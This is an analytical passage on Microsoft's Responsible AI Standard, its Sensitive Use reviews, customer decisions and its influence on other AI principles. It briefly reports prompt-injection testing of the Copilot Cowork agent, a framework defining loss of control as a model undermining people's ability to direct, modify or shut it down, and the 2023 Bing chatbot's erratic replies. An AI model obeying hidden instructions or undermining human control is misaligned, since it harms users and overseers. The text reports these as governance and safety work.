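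The accountability goals require a team to complete an Impact Assessment and get approval from its designated reviewers before development begins, so the reviewers can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, as well as whenever it adds a new use and before each new release stage. It must also state on the form whether the system is a Sensitive Use and, if so, report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which can impose further requirements. Restricted Uses, which are listed separately, have their own rules.

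Human control became goal A5 under accountability. A team has to name the people who will oversee the system, make sure they know when and how to interrupt it, and test whether they can do so in realistic conditions. It must also help them resist "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike the handover that Nadella had described, A5 lets a person step in without waiting for the model to flag a problem. If the system fails the test, however, the team only has to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the problem until it can be fixed.

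### Limits on voices and faces

The rules have changed what Microsoft sells. Its Custom Neural Voice service creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real one. The telephone company AT&T used it to let customers in a shop talk to Bugs Bunny, but it could also help a fraudster impersonate someone. After a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft restricted who could buy the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks to ensure that the speaker had taken part in making the voice.

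In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face analysis service, Azure Face, would retire the features that inferred a person's emotional state, gender or age. It said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, that such inferences might not hold across regions and groups, and that the technology raised privacy concerns.

Critics pointed out that the withdrawal was partial. Existing customers had another year to stop using the features, and Microsoft kept the technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. That exception is hard to reconcile with the scientific objection, since the software is no better at guessing feelings when the user is blind. It makes more sense as a judgment about consequences. A blind person who gets a wrong description of a friend's mood can ask the friend, but a job applicant may never learn that software classed her as nervous.

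### The 2026 redesign

Microsoft wrote its early rules for systems with a defined purpose, and those rules were harder to apply to generative AI. The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on memory and agents over the next two years, then rebuilt the whole Standard, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, for platforms on which customers build their own systems, and for finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind at the company, covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers through its own websites and products.

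Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular situations. The risks have become quite specific. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. Its developers tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack it, and they made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission. The new structure lets Microsoft revise its rules for agents without rewriting everything else, but it also makes the rules easier to loosen, and outsiders could detect that only by comparing the full text of each version.

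The Sensitive Interactions Policy, a new set of scenario requirements, partly reverses the book's advice that digital assistants should show "emotional intelligence". It requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour in chatbots and to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people.

Another set leads teams to the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's separate policy for its most advanced models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had thresholds for three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added harmful manipulation and loss of control. By then the company had a written procedure for testing control, a question the book had raised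 in 2018. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

The procedure starts with general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model does well enough on them to count as a frontier model, testers examine it for the dangerous capabilities, using extra training and tools to bring out everything it can do. They then rate each risk low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs safeguards that lower the rating to medium or low before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot find adequate safeguards.

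That promise is firmer than the 2022 goals, which let a team that missed a target continue if it had a plan. It still depends on Microsoft's judgment, because the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft has retrained it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft offers an OpenAI model largely unchanged, OpenAI would do most of the checking for these dangers, although the ordinary Standard still applies to the Microsoft product.

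### Reviews without published outcomes

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so cases submitted since 2019. More than 30 percent of the year's reviews concerned agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent concerned custom systems for particular customers. The company also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week, so they can't all have been deep investigations. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated process then directs them to the requirements for the product's level of risk.

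Microsoft does not say how many systems it refused, delayed or changed, either in its account of these reviews or in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post announcing the report. Horvitz's website mentions customer deals that the company declined or limited, but gives no total.

The report's detailed case studies all end in a release, though some describe real changes. The developers of an image generator made its filters for pictures of children stricter, knowing this would also block some harmless images. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records, only to selected American adults. Without a count of refusals, outsiders have to judge the system from its public failures and from the few refusals that executives have chosen to describe. Even a count would be hard to interpret by itself, since a low number could mean that staff drop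 bad ideas early or that reviewers approve almost everything.

### Pressure to release

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Prakash (2023) reported that within days the chatbot was giving angry and confused replies, and had told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, according to Neowin. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that long conversations could draw the chatbot away from its intended tone, and that it had released a limited preview to get feedback from real use.

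That is a reasonable defence of a preview, but the 2022 Standard already required teams to work out, before release, the conditions in which a system behaves reliably. Conversation length is an obvious condition to test. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed to online evidence that Microsoft had known of the chatbot's problems since November 2022. The company corrected the fault quickly once it became public, so the rules for responding to failures worked better than the rules for preventing them.

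Microsoft was also dismantling its Ethics and Society team, which had helped designers apply the principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it the following March, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In a recording of a meeting after the first cut, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

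Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could hire more people for this work while losing those most willing to object. Former employees said product teams often could not see how the office's principles applied to them, and that the Ethics and Society team had shown them how. The team had warned, for example, that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists, and suggested blocking the artists' names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without blocking the names, while the company said it had made other changes in response to the concerns. Scott, one of the executives Montgomery named as pressing for speed, now also oversees the safeguards, since he and Smith lead Microsoft's Responsible AI Council.

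### Decisions about customers

Microsoft has turned down some business. In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference that the Aether committee "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", while other contracts forbade uses such as face recognition. He named no customers, and when GeekWire asked for details, Microsoft sent only a general statement about the committee's purpose.

Smith later said that a Californian law enforcement agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. Microsoft refused to sell the agency its facial-recognition system because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, and its mistakes would have led police to hold innocent women and members of minorities disproportionately often. Microsoft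 appears to have given up this sale because of its fairness principle, though the evidence is Smith's own account.

In June 2018, more than 100 employees signed a letter asking Nadella to cancel Microsoft's $19.4 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and to refuse clients who violate international human rights law. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* noted that Microsoft had announced in January, the month the book came out, that its cloud could help the agency "accelerate facial recognition and identification". The head of the cloud business replied that the work involved no AI. Nadella called the separation of families "abhorrent" but kept the contract, according to Bach's *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (2018).

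If Microsoft's description of the work was right, the six principles barely applied to it. They concern how AI systems behave, and hosting an agency's email is not AI, whatever else the agency does. The employees wanted a rule about whom the company serves. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reports that they raised the issue again in 2019, over a contract between the same agency and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. GitHub kept the contract and promised $500,000 to charities that support immigrants.

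The gap mattered more in 2025. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The services included storage and AI, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

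Microsoft based the decision on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians whether or not the customer uses AI. The sanction was real but limited, because it applied to particular services and not to the ministry's whole relationship with the company. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Smith also said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content during the review, out of respect for the customer's privacy, and credited the Guardian with information that the company could not have obtained itself. This commitment to privacy protects ordinary customers, but it also makes this kind of misuse hard for Microsoft to discover until an outsider reports it.

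## How far did the book shape the AI principles of other companies and governments?

In the two years after *The Future Computed* appeared, many companies and governments published AI principles, and most of their lists look much like Microsoft's. The timing and the resemblance don't prove that the book influenced the later lists. The dates, the contents and the drafting history each need a separate check.

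### Early, but not first

In April 2016 Japan proposed principles for AI research to its G7 partners. Japan's fuller draft of July 2017 included transparency, safety, security, privacy and accountability, as well as controllability, which is not one of Microsoft's later principles. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, held a conference in California in January 2017 that produced the 23 Asilomar principles, on topics ranging from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons.

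Microsoft had also helped to write an earlier list, the eight tenets of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit it founded in September 2016 with Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google and IBM. According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), Eric Horvitz, who took part in the drafting for Microsoft, saw signs that lawyers at other companies were checking what the words might mean for business, but he thought nobody felt the final text was a compromise. The first of the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* is to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Sixteen months later, Microsoft wrote under inclusiveness that AI technologies should "benefit and empower everyone". Microsoft was probably reusing language it had agreed with its competitors.

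The table compares the book's principles with seven other lists. "Yes" means that a list names the subject in a principle, either alone or with other subjects. "Part" means that the list covers the subject only in passing or in a narrower form.

| List | Fair | Reliable, safe | Private, secure | Inclusive | Transparent | Accountable | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI tenets, September 2016 | no | yes | yes | part | yes | part | Horvitz helped draft |
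| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | no | yes | yes | part | part | yes | None known |
| *The Future Computed*, January 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Author |
| Google's AI Principles, June 2018 | yes | yes | yes | no | part | yes | None known |
| EU expert group's guidelines, April 2019 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | No seat on the group |
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | One of more than 50 experts |
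| US Defense Department principles, February 2020 | yes | yes | part | no | yes | yes | Represented on the advisory board |
| Rome Call for AI Ethics, February 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Among the first signatories |

None of the later lists credits the book. They overlap with it heavily, but two groups that ask what could go wrong with a lending or hiring system will both arrive at fairness and privacy without copying. Shared oddities would be better evidence of influence, because separate groups are less likely to arrive at them independently. The book oddly has no principle on human control and does not discuss uses that a company should refuse, but most of the later lists do not share these omissions.

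Google's list, for instance, was clearly a response to employee protests in early 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military recognise objects in drone footage. The company's leaders had been working on principles since that backlash began, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018). Unlike Microsoft's book, the list named four categories of AI that Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

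The European Commission's expert group also started from sources other than Microsoft's book. It derived seven requirements from EU fundamental rights and four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three principles have close counterparts in medical ethics and reached the group largely through AI4People, a 2018 framework whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was a member of the group. The first of the seven requirements is human agency and oversight. Microsoft had no seat in the group, though companies such as Google and IBM did. When the group's guidelines came out, Microsoft's Kutterer called them "the richest guidance to date" in *Guidelines released for ethical and trustworthy AI*.

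Microsoft was more directly involved in the OECD's work. Its technology policy director, Carolyn Nguyen, sat on the expert group for the business delegation, alongside an IBM executive, according to the OECD list of members. DeepMind, OpenAI and Japan also sent members. Japan's member, Osamu Sudoh, had chaired the conference that produced the Japanese draft of 2017. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 (OECD, 2024), and 42 countries adopted the principles that May, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). Nguyen's seat gave Microsoft a chance to press its views, but we can't tell from it which words, if any, came from the company.

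The same caution applies to the US Defense Department. Its principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, whose members included executives from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence*. The board spent 15 months gathering views. It proposed that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover combat as well as office work, according to *A Closer Look* from JAIC, the department's AI centre.

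The Rome Call is the best candidate for direct influence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, promoted it, and Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government signed it on the first day. Its six principles match Microsoft's one for one: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Neither list has a separate principle on human control. Smith had met Pope Francis a year earlier, when Microsoft and the Academy announced a joint prize for research on AI ethics. All of these terms were in wide use by 2020, so the match does not prove influence, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

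### What the surveys counted

Two surveys measured how similar AI principles were across organizations. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of guidelines by searching the web, existing collections and the documents' own references, then coded the text by theme. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and harm prevention in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No theme appeared in all 84. They also found that documents using the same word differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it.

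*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), sorted 47 principles from 36 prominent documents, including Microsoft's principles, into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, and privacy and accountability each appeared in 97 percent. The result for fairness depends on a broad definition that includes equality and inclusiveness, so a promise to share AI's benefits widely can count. The table above uses a narrower definition, and two of its eight lists have no fairness principle.

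Both surveys show that drafters converged on a vocabulary, but not who influenced whom, because coders record which themes are present and not where the drafters got them. Even carefully ordering the documents by date would not establish influence, since many drafters had read the same research on biased algorithms, attended the same conferences and worked from the same privacy law. Microsoft itself credited an annual research meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning with raising awareness of bias.

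One result in the survey by Fjeld and colleagues counts against the book as a general template. Human control of technology appeared in 69 percent of the documents, or about 25 of the 36, but it is missing from Microsoft's list. If most drafters had started from that list, they would have had to notice the omission and add the principle themselves.

### Courses, a questionnaire and an oath

Microsoft could spread its principles more directly by teaching them. *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, a unit of its free online training, repeats parts of the book almost word for word, including the statement of the fairness principle. The unit turns each principle into tasks, such as having people with disabilities test a system. It drops the book's advice about emotional intelligence and adds, under accountability, that people should keep "meaningful control" over highly autonomous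 systems. Microsoft's entry-level AI certificate, AI-900, tested candidates on all six principles.

This certainly passes the principles on to people who build and buy AI systems, many of whom will never read an OECD recommendation. It is much less clear what those people do with them. The unit invites organisations to consider Microsoft's perspective while developing their own principles, and a developer can pass a test on fairness without ever measuring an error rate.

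Microsoft also had a documented role in an international reporting scheme. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD turned it into a questionnaire on how companies identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other topics. About 20 organisations, including Microsoft, had published answers by that spring. Microsoft then contributed to version 2.0 through an informal task force led by the OECD. This influence came more from the company's later compliance work than from the book. Answers about a company's practices are more useful to an outsider than a list of values, but answering is voluntary and companies report on themselves.

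The clearest case of the book prompting someone to act is an oath for AI practitioners. In the foreword, Smith and Shum wondered in passing whether coders might one day take a Hippocratic Oath, as doctors do, and wrote, "That could make sense." Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, saw the passage and drafted an oath in March 2018, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* (2018). He wanted university students to recite it before graduating. It asks them to prevent harm when they can, and to remember that behind the data are people whose "freedom, family, or economic stability" their software may affect. Dellot (2017) had already raised the idea of such an oath in *A Hippocratic Oath for AI Developers?*, eleven months before the book came out.

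The oath has not caught on. In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) found the field divided. One supporter noted that AI practitioners need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects, while the computer scientist Daniel Roy called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to be useful. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) was still proposing a new oath, named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, because engineers were graduating without one. OCTAI, a project on theology and AI at Oxford, has organised a workshop to write another.

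Some evidence suggests that words alone would change little. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers work-related ethical dilemmas. Telling people to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, made no observable difference to their decisions. An oath sworn in public might influence people more than a code read on a screen, but its effect would have to last for years.

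### What critics say about principles

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why medicine is a poor model for AI ethics. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. Their profession has a long record of working out what its norms require in particular cases, and tested methods for applying them. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. AI developers had none of this, and they worked for companies whose interests could conflict with those of the people their systems affected. Two firms could therefore endorse "fairness" and build quite different systems.

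Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, accepts much of this diagnosis but sees the main problem as lying with engineers. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would set technical standards and discipline its members. An engineer whose manager wanted to skip a bias test could then refuse by pointing to the risk of losing their licence. But licensing would also keep some capable people out, and it is hard to say who the engineer is when a model has thousands of contributors and AI writes much of the code.

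In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made the more hostile argument that the industry promoted ethics to avoid legally binding limits. Companies, he wrote, supported either voluntary principles alone or moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, but opposed restrictive regulation that bans some uses. On this view, Microsoft's requests for legislation do not answer this criticism, because a facial recognition law that requires accuracy tests and lets sales continue is moderate regulation.

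Business interests held 26 of the 56 seats on the EU's AI expert group, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that colleagues had softened the "red lines" he had helped draft against uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring. He called the result "ethics washing".

In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, treated the guidelines as one stage in building a wider system of governance. Defenders of principles can point to the EU's AI Act, which five years later cited the seven requirements in its preamble and banned social scoring, a red line that the group had softened. Ochigame's theory predicts companies' preferences better than it predicts what legislatures do. Still, the Act exempts military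 uses, so it does not cover Metzinger's other example.

Elizabeth Seger offered a more modest defence in 2022. She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for writing technical rules, but argued that their main value is in shaping the culture in which developers work. This effect is hard to test but plausible, since an engineer can more easily raise a concern about bias if her employer has publicly promised fairness.

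A company can also withdraw its promises. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. These specific prohibitions had made Google's list stronger than Microsoft's. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described the new text's reference to human rights as "almost meaningless".

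### Frontier frameworks

On the day it revised its principles, Google published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Like Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including Microsoft promised to publish such a framework, and by 2025, 12 companies had done so.

Among developers of the most advanced models, these frameworks have largely replaced lists of principles as the main safety norm. California's SB 53 gives them legal force, which no company's list of principles had. The frameworks are also more specific than the six principles because they tie a test result to an action. But they are not yet demanding. When Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, the scores ranged from 8 to 35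 percent.

The frameworks also cover far fewer kinds of harm. Their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks don't apply to a lending model that rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group, or to a chatbot that blind customers can't use. Banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI still rely on the older principles of fairness, privacy and transparency, and increasingly apply them through auditable standards. Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot are among the Microsoft products certified under one of these, ISO 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.
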